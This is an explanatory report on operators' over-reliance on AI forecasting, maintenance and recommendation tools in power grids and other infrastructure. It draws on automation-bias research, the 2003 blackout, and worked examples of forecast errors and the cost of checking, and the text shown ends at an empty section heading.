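# Over-reliance on AI decision-support tools in infrastructure operation, and measurable standards for their responsible use

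## What the tools do and what over-reliance means

People who run power grids, water systems, railways and pipelines increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software to forecast conditions, warn of faults or recommend actions. The software is a decision-support tool if a person keeps the authority to act. The operator is the person who acts on its output, whether in a control room or a maintenance planning office. Over-reliance means following a tool's output, or assuming nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, when the tool is wrong and the operator could have caught the error. Companies and regulators can address over-reliance through general principles or through measurable standards, which state a quantity, a test method, a threshold and a consequence. For example, a measurable standard might require operators to catch nine in ten planted errors in a yearly drill or stop using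 the tool until they retrain.

### Three kinds of tool

Demand forecasting was among the first uses of machine learning in power systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, with neural networks predicting load over short periods. Forecasts now also cover wind output, which helps a grid operator decide how much spare generation to keep ready, and river inflow, which helps a dam operator decide how much water to release before a storm. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, has two forecasting tools in service, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers that can change their demand quickly. Both look two hours ahead in five-minute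 steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast averages several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

Predictive maintenance means scheduling inspections or repairs based on a model's estimate of an asset's condition instead of at fixed intervals. The estimate may be an anomaly score, which measures how far current readings depart from the equipment's normal behaviour. Engineers can produce this score with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs unusual readings badly, and the size of the mismatch is the score. Other models estimate remaining life or the probability of failure within some period. ERCOT gives the example of a decision tree, which uses a chain of if-then questions about past data to predict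 whether a transformer needs maintenance. A planner with such predictions for several hundred transformers uses them to decide which ones crews visit first and which get no visit that year, and so relies on the low scores as well as the high ones.

Other tools recommend actions. A transmission line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags. If protective equipment then disconnects the line, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may also overload. An operator who sees this coming can lower output at one power station and raise it at another, or open and close switches to reroute the flow. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers have mostly looked for such plans by hand, using simulations and their own experience. A recommending tool searches far more combinations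 and shows the operator a plan or a short list. Railway traffic management systems similarly offer dispatchers new routes when trains run late, though Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that these systems still rely heavily on conventional optimisation methods, with growing interest in machine learning.

### From sensor to decision

In this invented example, a line brings power into a city from the north, and a heatwave will load it heavily by five in the afternoon. The table traces one recommendation about this line from the meter to the switch and shows where somebody could stop an error.

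| Step | What happens | How an error gets in | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Meters and switches send readings to the control room every few seconds | A meter sticks, or the record of a switch's position is out of date | A field crew, or an operator who compares the meters at both ends of the line |
| Estimate | Software reconciles the readings into one picture of the grid and fills gaps where meters fail | A plausible estimate covers up a bad reading | An engineer who reviews large gaps between measured and estimated values |
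| Model | The tool forecasts the flow at five o'clock and searches for a plan to relieve the line | Today's weather or demand lies outside the data that trained the model | A forecaster who looks at a second forecast and at the tool's recent errors |
| Screen | The display shows a warning and a recommended plan | The display omits the uncertainty or the age of the data | An operator who opens the readings behind the warning |
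| Decision | The operator accepts, changes or rejects the plan | The operator accepts a plan that other evidence contradicts | A colleague, or the operator, using the shift log and a separate study |
| Result | New readings show whether the flow has fallen | The operator assumes that the plan worked | An operator who watches the line after switching |

The first rows describe ordinary control-room equipment. The system that gathers readings and sends commands is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and the software that reconciles the readings is called a state estimator. Other programs raise alarms and test what would happen if another piece of equipment failed. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these systems for the US Department of Energy and found little correlation between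 them, so staff have to look at each output separately and draw their own conclusions. Checking them separately takes time, but it also gives an operator several places to notice an inconsistency.

The protection these checks give depends on the information they use. If the tool has the wrong position for a switch, a simulation that uses the same database will confirm the mistake, but a phone call to the substation can reveal it. The checks also take time. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, as Cassiadoro and colleagues point out, and an operator dealing with one has little time to work through the right-hand column of the table.

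### Advice, automatic control and language models

Much of the automation in infrastructure controls equipment directly. Automatic generation control, for example, adjusts the output of power stations to hold the grid's frequency and its scheduled exchanges with neighbouring grids, without anyone approving each adjustment. Engineers have to make such a controller safe through its design, limits and backup. With a decision-support tool, the company also counts on a person to stop bad output before it reaches the equipment. Over-reliance removes that protection, even though the operator still has the authority to refuse. If an operator approves every plan within two seconds, the grid behaves much as it would under automatic control, but without the engineering that automatic control requires.

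The tools described so far mostly use classical machine learning. Developers train a model on past examples, such as temperatures paired with the demand that followed, and the model returns a number or a category. By the next day the company knows the actual demand and can score the forecast. Developers train a large language model on a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it returns text. It can answer questions about procedures, summarise a pile of alarms or draft a plan, but it can also produce fluent statements that are false. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* attributes these errors to the model's reliance on the probability of words rather than knowledge of what they mean. If a summary leaves out an important alarm, no meter reading the next day will reveal the omission, so this kind of error is harder to score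 than a wrong forecast.

*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California Independent System Operator, describes the grid company's pilot of such an assistant with the software vendor Open Access Technology International. The assistant uses large language models to help manage planned maintenance requests, which equipment owners submit before they take a line or a power station out of service. Somebody has to verify each request and coordinate it with the others, because two outages that are harmless separately can be dangerous on the same day. The company expects faster verification and better awareness among operators if the prototype meets its performance targets. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the vendor first held months of sessions with more than 200 of the grid company's staff,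 then trained the underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. A member of the project told the outlet that "we're not really doing predictions here". Even in this modest role, the assistant could contribute to harm. If it overlooks a conflict between two requests and the reviewer trusts its summary, the reviewer makes the same kind of mistake as an operator who assumes that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded.

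### What counts as over-reliance

In the northern line example, suppose a crew has taken a neighbouring line out of service and telephoned the control room, where someone wrote the call in the shift log. The tool's data still show the neighbouring line as available, so the tool calculates that the northern line will stay at 85% of its limit, when the true figure is 105%, and shows no warning.

An operator who takes the empty screen as proof that all is well, and so misses the overload, makes an **omission error**, which means missing a problem because the tool did not report it. If the tool instead recommends sending more power over the neighbouring line, an operator who has read the log and carries out the plan anyway makes a **commission error**, which means acting on wrong output despite evidence against it. Both are over-reliance. An omission error leaves less of a trace because the system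 has no recommendation or acceptance to store.

Two habits lead to these errors. **Automation bias** is the tendency to favour automated output over other available evidence. For example, an operator sees both the log entry and the screen but gives the screen more weight than it deserves. **Complacency** is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An operator who used to compare the meters with the screen every hour might, after a quiet spring, do so only once a shift. The two habits need different remedies because a complacent operator may never look at the contrary evidence. Making a log entry more prominent, for instance, doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the log.

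**Under-reliance** is rejecting or ignoring a tool's output when it is right. If the tool correctly warns of an overload and the operator dismisses the warning because last month's was false, the line may fail. Drawing on decades of control-room experience, Cassiadoro and colleagues describe operations staff as traditionally hesitant to accept new tools. They list accuracy, a clear display and the option of taking manual control among the things staff need before they accept one. A company that has spent years persuading its staff to use a tool may be slow to notice when they use it too readily.

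The second condition for over-reliance is that the operator could have caught the error, which people easily forget after an accident. If the crew had never telephoned and no meter had shown anything odd, it would have been reasonable for the operator to follow the tool. The fault would lie with the data or with the company that let the tool use that data. Whether an operator could have caught an error depends on their information, time and training, and investigators who already know the outcome tend to overestimate all three.

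Nor does following a tool often amount to over-reliance. Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, of which 980 are right, while an operator working alone would get 950 right. Someone who accepts everything makes 20 mistakes, and someone who ignores the tool makes 50. Accepting is the sensible default, and the operator adds value only by finding some of the 20. Three invented operators show how little the acceptance rate reveals about that:

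| Operator | Accepts | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 90% | 18 | 98 |
| Rejects when the log or meters disagree | 98% | 5 | 5 |

The random rejecter looks the most independent of the three operators but performs worst, with 116 mistakes. The careful checker accepts almost as often as the operator who accepts everything, but makes only 10 mistakes. The over-reliance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that an operator follows, is 100% for the operator who accepts everything, 90% for the random rejecter and 25% for the careful checker. The under-reliance rate, which is the share of right outputs that an operator rejects, is zero, 10% and about 0.5% respectively. To calculate either rate, someone must establish which outputs were wrong, because a record of clicks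 does not show this. The over-reliance rate also counts errors that nobody could have caught, so it is an upper limit on over-reliance in the strict sense.

### How far deployment has gone

By late 2026, forecasting and maintenance planning are the established uses of these tools. The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan clean energy* describes AI as already in use for forecasting, asset performance and system planning, and treats an AI "control room operator" as something the country could build. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, similarly reports that utilities use AI for demand forecasting and maintenance prioritisation, but that outputs that are uneven or cannot be audited are holding up wider deployment.

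Tools that recommend actions and language-model assistants are at an earlier stage. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room. In August 2025, ERCOT in Texas listed language models only among potential uses and called its adoption of AI slow, partly because the models' results are hard to interpret. *California ISO 2025 year in review* (Mainzer, 2025) describes the California assistant as still a pilot. NESO, Great Britain's grid company, presents its control-room work as a set of innovation projects in *The Volta programme*, and one of its project reports gives a prototype as the aim. These are the companies' own descriptions, and companies have reasons to publicise a pilot early, so if anything they probably overstate how much operators depend on such assistants today.

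Little data supports this picture. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 58 were system operators (the companies that run grids). The survey took place between late 2022 and early 2023, before most of the language-model projects described here, and covered uses under consideration as well as uses in place. CIGRÉ's working group also based its warning about over-reliance on finance, where AI is already widespread, rather than on incidents on the grid. Similar surveys are hard to find for water systems, railways and pipelines. Regulators have started asking about AI use. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency".

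The number of installed tools would be a poor measure of dependence, because a utility may own a forecasting tool that its operators ignore, or one whose output they have not questioned in years. Distinguishing these cases requires records of what the tool showed and what the operator then did. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct" what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

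## How operators come to depend on a tool

Operators usually stop checking a tool gradually, without deciding to, over months or years in which it works well. Their attention moves to other tasks, they no longer expect errors because errors are rare, and their own skill at the job fades. Meanwhile the company may remove the staff or instruments that made checking possible. Psychologists have studied the changes in attention, expectation and skill for decades, but almost entirely in students, pilots and medical staff. Very few of their experiments involved people who run power grids, water systems, railways or pipelines. The results are good evidence that these changes occur, but not a reliable basis for estimating how often they occur in control rooms.

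### Attention moves to other tasks

Suppose the operator in the northern line example used to compare the meters at both ends of the line every hour, which took five minutes. After the company installs a tool that monitors the line, the operator spends those five minutes on outage requests and telephone calls. The company bought the tool partly to free up this time. The change is complacency only if the operator now checks the meters too rarely.

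*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In one experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well in either case. The review found complacency among experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Automation bias also affected teams, so a second person in the control room is a weaker safeguard than it appears if both people look at the same screen.

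*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, which compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. These percentages cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they do not show that people would be better off without one.

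Later research supports the basic finding but suggests a smaller effect in some settings. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers, focusing mainly on healthcare, and kept 74 studies. Where they could pool results, wrong advice from a clinical tool raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no tool. They identified workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that affect the bias. The problem has persisted since the simple aids of the 1990s. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports an experiment in which nursing students and a few licensed nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by a larger margin, even though the display also contained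 data that contradicted the wrong predictions.

People can look at evidence without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran two experiments in which people supervised a simulated technical process with a fault-diagnosis aid. Some participants followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened the readings that contradicted it. They either failed to register the readings or discounted them. A log showing that an operator opened a meter reading therefore does not prove that the operator compared it with the tool's output.

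Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the cause is always too much trust and the remedy is always training or a new procedure. They studied omission errors with alerting systems, including a healthcare case, and found that several different mechanisms can produce them. An operator may distrust a tool and still miss an overload it failed to report, because dealing with its warnings about other lines takes up the whole shift. Training that operator to trust the tool less would achieve little. The objection is a good reason not to infer the cause from the outcome, but it does not affect the definition used here, which covers what the operator did, whatever the reason.

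### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario is the clearest large example of an omission error in infrastructure. An alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed because of a programming fault. The program was ordinary software, and no AI was involved.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon in its 2004 final report. The alarm program stopped at about 14:14 with no sign that it had failed. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators relied heavily on alarms to learn of changes on their system, and none sounded for these losses, so they took no action. Just after 16:05, another major line disconnected under the extra load, and within minutes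 the failure spread far beyond Ohio, cutting power to about 50 million people.

This counts as over-reliance only if the operators could have caught the error, and there is evidence that they could. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned about a line between the two systems that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's computers had neither an alarm nor a log entry for it, so the call was evidence that the alarms had missed something. Other callers reported more trouble during the next hour. The operators did not recognise that their computers had a problem until about 15:42, after they had lost the third line.

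However, the company had made the mistake much easier to make. When the computer that hosted the alarm program failed at 14:41, an automatic alert went to the technical staff, who restarted the computer without asking the control room whether the alarms worked. The task force also blamed poor tree-trimming, weak planning and inadequate support from the regional grid coordinator, so complacency was not the only cause of the blackout. The lesson for AI tools is that operators who treat silence as good news need some independent sign that the tool is still running.

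### Errors become too rare to expect

Operators learn to check a tool that often makes mistakes. If one in 20 recommendations is wrong, an operator who sees ten recommendations a shift will see a mistake every two shifts and soon learn which kinds of recommendation to doubt. If only one in 5,000 is wrong, the same operator, working 200 shifts a year, will see a mistake every two and a half years on average. Many operators will never have seen the tool fail, and a new recruit may work beside colleagues who have not either.

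Operators also notice fewer errors than the tool makes. If a plan overstates the danger on a line, the operator switches unnecessarily and no overload follows, just as if the warning had been right. Unless told that the warning was wrong, the operator counts this as another success. There is some evidence that such feedback helps. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Kurvers and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies in which people and AI worked together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but results were relatively better in studies where participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct.

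Years of good service are hard to reproduce in a short experiment. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, came closer than most experiments by focusing on the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. They separated wrong advice from missing advice because people have to do different things to catch them. An operator can compare wrong advice with the meters, but must already be looking at the meters to notice that advice is missing.

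*The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (2020) reports an experiment in which groups of participants were told that their tool was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, or were told nothing about its reliability. Participants with the supposedly perfect tool followed it consistently, took half as long to decide and looked at half as many sources of information. The other groups mostly looked at as much information as people without a tool. Checking less makes sense when a tool is perfect. The danger in a control room is that a tool that errs once in 5,000 times can also seem perfect after three years without a visible mistake.

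### What a check is worth

Checking a tool's output takes time and is not always worthwhile. Let *c* be the value of that time, *p* the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, and *L* the loss that finding it would prevent. The expected gain from checking is *p* × *d* × *L*, and a check is worthwhile when this exceeds *c*.

Suppose an engineer's check of a recommendation costs $200 and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs the utility $500,000 in damaged equipment. If the tool is wrong once in 100 times, each check prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $4,000, in damage. If it is wrong once in 5,000 times, each check prevents an average of only $80. Checking breaks even at one error in 2,000, so a manager who stops the checks once the tool errs less often than that is making the right financial decision for the utility.

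A failed line can stop trains, close factories and cut off hospitals, and the utility pays for only part of this. If the public's loss is $50 million, a check at one error in 5,000 is worth an average of $8,000 to the public, and checking remains worthwhile until errors are rarer than one in 200,000. As tools improve, more decisions fall between the company's break-even point and the public's, where the company has a financial reason to stop checking even though the public would still benefit from it.

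| Error rate | Chance of finding an error | Loss prevented | Expected gain per check | Pays at $200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80% | $500,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | $500,000 | $400 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | $500,000 | $150 | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | 80% | $500,000 | $80 | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | 80% | $50 million | $8,000 | Yes |

The two rows for one error in 1,000 differ only in *d*, the engineer's chance of finding an error. If *d* falls from 80% to 30%, the check costs more than it saves. A company that neglects its engineers' skills may then correctly conclude that their checks are no longer worth the money, and come to depend on the tool even more. Restoring the skill might be the reasonable response, but anyone who treats *d* as fixed will not learn this from the formula.

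An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose the tool that fails once in 5,000 times makes all its errors in the most extreme 2% of conditions. Its error rate in those conditions is then one in 100, so a check is worth $4,000 to the utility during a heatwave and nothing on a mild day. An operator who learned to trust the tool during a mild spring would therefore underestimate its error rate in an August heatwave.

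The formula also leaves out the harm done when a person checks a correct recommendation and wrongly rejects it. If this happens once in 100 checks and costs $100,000 each time, it adds about $1,000 to the cost of each check, five times the cost of the engineer's time. At an error rate of one in 5,000, checking would then cost the utility far more than it saves, although it would still save the public more than it costs. Much recent research suggests that people do reject good advice that often.

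### When people rely too little

The early experiments mostly tested what happens when the tool is wrong. Since then tools have improved, and researchers have increasingly compared a person using a tool with the tool working alone. They repeatedly find that people do better with a tool than unaided, but that people with a highly accurate tool often do worse than the tool alone. *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues, 2025), published in an IEEE journal, addresses this result.

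In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites the paper and lists similar results from medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. It attributes these results mainly to people overriding correct advice. They underestimate the tool, trust human judgement more, and feel a need to contribute because they are responsible for the decision. In one of its examples, experienced radiologists diagnosed a form of lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy, while an AI system achieved 80%, so when such a doctor overrules the system, the system is more likely to be right.

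The experiment with stated reliabilities fits this account, because participants who knew that their tool was 80% or 90% reliable made worse decisions than if they had accepted all of its advice. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave luggage screeners 4.5 seconds instead of nine to inspect each X-ray image, to test whether time pressure would make people rely more on the tool. The shorter time did not improve the joint performance of person and tool, so time pressure alone is not a reliable way to make people defer when they should.

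This seems to contradict Skitka and colleagues, but the same person can rely on a tool too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, and an operator rejects ten of its outputs, three of them wrong and seven right. The operator ends up right in 91 cases, fewer than the tool alone. The operator followed two of the five wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected seven of the 95 right ones, an under-reliance rate of about 7%. If the company looks only at the 91 and tells the operator to trust the tool more, the operator may stop catching the three errors as well as stop rejecting the seven correct outputs.

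Whether that would be a loss depends on what the mistakes cost, and laboratory studies usually score every error equally. If a wrongful rejection costs $10,000 because a more expensive power station has to run, and a catch prevents $500,000 of damage, this operator wastes $70,000 and saves $1.5 million. The research on overriding therefore gives strong reason not to tell operators to be generally sceptical, but little reason to remove them from decisions where a rare error is very expensive. Most of that research also uses tasks such as inspecting an image, where people form their own opinion within seconds. A grid operator given a plan that involves six switches may have no opinion of their own to prefer over the tool's.

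### Skills fade

People need a rough idea of what the right forecast would be to catch a wrong one, and they keep the ability to form that idea by making forecasts themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work through which operators maintain their skill, then leaves them to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill.

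For a long time, this argument rested more on reasoning and aviation experience than on measurements of experts at work. A Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provided such measurements. It compared examinations done without AI before and after four clinics introduced a system that points out possible growths on the video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

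A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, but the study cannot establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the difference. The doctors may also have grown used to waiting for the system's prompts rather than lost a skill, and such a change in attention might reverse more quickly. In the short run, the result for a utility is similar in either case, because staff perform worse when the tool is unavailable than they did before they had it.

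An earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined how performance varies with how much is automated, both when the automation works and when it fails. They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much of the work each did, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then calculated how closely this ranking matched performance, on a scale from −1 (more automation always goes with worse performance) to +1 (always better). More automation tended to go with better performance while it worked (an average of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (an average of −0.34 across nine experiments).

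They also found that the fall was steepest between automation that analyses a situation and automation that chooses the action. Across six experiments that spanned this boundary, the averages were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This would suggest that a tool which recommends switching plans creates more dependence than one which forecasts the load, because the operator no longer practises choosing. The second average is fragile, though, because the results for the individual experiments include a test of breakdown for only two of the six. Both come from the same Berlin research group, and one is the work by Manzey and colleagues described above. The method also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. Finally, a complete breakdown is easier to notice than bad advice, so the meta-analysis is better evidence of the need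 for a fallback than of the effects of errors that look like normal output.

Its relevance to control rooms is disputed. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used students, and the three with experts involved drones, air traffic control and pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their later test of the idea with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. The result conflicts with the meta-analysis and is some of the closest evidence to infrastructure operation. Professional crews may have kept enough understanding of the plant through their training and procedures to avoid the fall. But a short simulator session cannot show what happens to such crews after five years with an excellent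 tool.

### The company removes the means of checking

Some dependence comes from financial pressure to cut backups and has little to do with the psychology of the person on shift. A utility that installs a good load-forecasting tool still has a forecaster who prepares a second forecast, a subscription to another weather service and a spare set of meters. These backups cost money every year, and they look less necessary the longer the tool performs well.

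The cost-of-checking formula shows why a sensible manager would cut the forecasters who check the tool. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 checks a year at $200 each, for a total of $200,000. If the tool makes one error in 5,000 cases, the checks catch 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the utility $500,000, the checks save the utility an expected $80,000 a year. Abolishing the post therefore improves its budget by $120,000 a year. If each missed error costs the public $50 million, abolishing the post costs the public an expected $8 million a year, but in most years no loss occurs and the saving seems to have no downside.

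Other changes are less deliberate. Because the tool reduces the work per line, the company gives each operator more lines to watch, which leaves no time for checking. An experienced forecaster retires, and the replacement learns to run the tool but never to forecast without it. A manager may require a written explanation when an operator rejects a recommendation but not when the operator accepts one. An operator who wrongly rejects a recommendation then faces paperwork and embarrassment, while a wrong acceptance can be recorded as the tool's mistake.

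Researchers have much less evidence about these organizational changes than about attention or skill. The usual experiments, in which a volunteer spends an hour at a simulator, cannot reproduce them because they don't involve staff losses or budget constraints. Researchers would need staffing records, training records and maintenance budgets from before and after a utility adopts a tool, and the utility has little reason to publish these.

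Removing the forecaster and the spare meters also changes who is at fault. While they remain, an operator who follows a wrong forecast without consulting them has over-relied on the tool. Once they are gone, the operator may have no way to discover the error, in which case following the forecast is reasonable. Under the strict definition, over-reliance therefore falls to zero when the utility depends on the tool completely. A regulator who examined only the operator's conduct would miss this dependence. The regulator would also need to ask what information and help the operator had five years earlier.

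## How reliance on forecasts fails

The harm from depending on a tool is easiest to see with forecasts, because their errors can be measured by the next day. Most forecasts are good. Many of the companies that balance supply and demand on North American grids aim to forecast the daily peak to within about 3%. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, missed that target on only one day between 1 and 23 December 2022, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes grid reliability standards. On the 23rd, during a severe cold spell, PJM underestimated its peak by at least 8%.

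### What AI forecasts improve

The best-documented recent gains are in weather forecasting, which feeds into forecasts of demand, wind output and river flow. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 and reported that its AI model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing power its conventional model needs. Because each forecast takes so little computing power, a centre can run many versions from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

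NOAA found that its first version predicted tropical cyclone tracks better at longer range but predicted intensity worse. A utility deciding where to send repair crews before a hurricane needs accurate forecasts of both track and intensity.

ERCOT expects machine learning to improve electricity demand forecasts because older methods often assume straight-line relationships that a modern grid does not follow. In severe cold, for example, homes with heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, and FERC and NERC note that hourly demand at −10°F (−23°C) can reach four times its level at freezing. A flexible model can learn this curve only if its training data include days cold enough to show the steep part, which three mild winters would not provide.

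### What an average error hides

Suppose a grid company forecasts tomorrow's peak demand at 50,000 MW. Its tool has an average error of 2%, or 1,000 MW, and the company keeps three times that amount, 3,000 MW, of spare generation ready. If demand comes in 9% above the forecast, the error is 4,500 MW and the company is 1,500 MW short. It must then buy power from its neighbours or disconnect customers.

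The company cannot tell from the 2% figure how often this will happen. The table compares three hypothetical tools over 100 days. On three of those days, the weather is extreme and demand exceeds the forecast. For each tool, the company sets its reserve at three times the tool's average miss.

| Tool | Miss on 97 ordinary days | Miss on 3 extreme days | Average miss | Reserve | Uncovered on extreme days |
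|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW (2%) | 3,000 MW | None |
| Uneven | 890 MW | 4,500 MW | 1,000 MW (2%) | 3,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Uneven, after an upgrade | 445 MW | 4,500 MW | 570 MW (1.1%) | 1,700 MW | 2,800 MW |

The steady and uneven tools have the same average error, but only the uneven one leaves the company short. The upgrade halves errors on ordinary days but doesn't reduce them on extreme days. Because the average error falls, the company cuts its reserve to match, and the shortfall on an extreme day nearly doubles. Few real companies would cut this far, because they also hold reserves against other events, such as the sudden loss of a large power station. Still, a more accurate tool can make a grid less safe if managers judge it by its average error. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for the Texas and federal energy regulators, likewise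 told S&P Global (2023) that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

A single figure also does not show how uncertain the forecast is on a particular day. A forecast of 50,000 MW might mean 49,000 to 51,000 MW on a mild day and 46,000 to 56,000 MW when an Arctic front is approaching. An operator who sees only the 50,000 has no reason to treat the two days differently. If a weather centre supplies 50 versions of tomorrow's weather, the company can convert each into a demand forecast. If five of the 50 exceed 53,000 MW, the chance of exhausting the 3,000 MW reserve is about one in ten, provided that the 50 versions cover the real uncertainty. They may not, because if the weather model cannot produce a record cold spell, all 50 versions will miss it.

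### Conditions the model has not met

A model may be unreliable outside the range of its training data, yet its output will look the same as on any other day. Conditions can be outside that range because of the weather, but also when a large data centre opens, thousands of households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, or a cold spell falls on a public holiday.

Forecasts can overestimate demand as well as underestimate it. In the summer of 2023, wildfire smoke drifted over PJM's territory. *Impacts from Smoke on Solar Generation and Load in PJM Interconnection's RTO* describes temperatures up to six degrees below forecast and demand at times more than 3% below forecast, while the smoke also cut solar output. Demand fell during hot, normally sunny hours, when it usually stays high. Overestimating demand is less dangerous than a shortage, but the company may pay to run power stations it does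 not need.

Operators can sometimes spot the problem when several forecasts in a row miss in the same direction. Ordinary errors fall on both sides of the true figure, so four consecutive forecasts that are too low suggest that something has changed. This check helps much more with a lasting change, such as a new data centre, than with a two-day storm, which may end before the pattern is clear.

### Two forecasts with the same weakness

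A second forecast adds little protection if it relies on the same inputs as the first. Suppose two demand models use the same weather forecast. Each model's error has a shared part, which comes from the weather forecast, and a separate part of its own. Suppose the typical size (standard deviation) of the shared part is 900 MW and that of the separate part is 400 MW. Unrelated errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical error of either demand forecast is √(900² + 400²), or about 985 MW.

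If the company averages the two forecasts, the separate parts of their errors partly cancel, but the shared part remains. The typical error falls by only 4%, from 985 MW to √(900² + 400²/2), or 943 MW. If the forecasts had shared no error, averaging would have reduced the typical error by 29%, to 985/√2, or 696 MW.

The two forecasts also tend to agree. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared error, so they typically differ by √2 × 400, or 566 MW, although each is typically wrong by 985 MW. An operator who sees 50,000 MW from one model and 50,300 MW from the other may take this as confirmation, even if both are too low because the shared weather forecast has the cold front arriving six hours late.

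Adding an AI weather model to a physics-based one brings in more variety than adding a second demand model. But the AI model AIFS starts from the same estimate of the atmosphere's current state as ECMWF's physics-based model, so an error in that estimate affects both.

The remaining safeguard is a person who can estimate demand roughly before looking at the tool. When staff stop making these estimates, the record of manual adjustments changes. If forecasters used to alter the tool's figure by several hundred megawatts on unusual days and now never do, either the tool has improved on such days or nobody is forming a separate view. The company can find out which by comparing forecast errors on unusual days before and after the adjustments stopped.

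### Winter Storm Elliott

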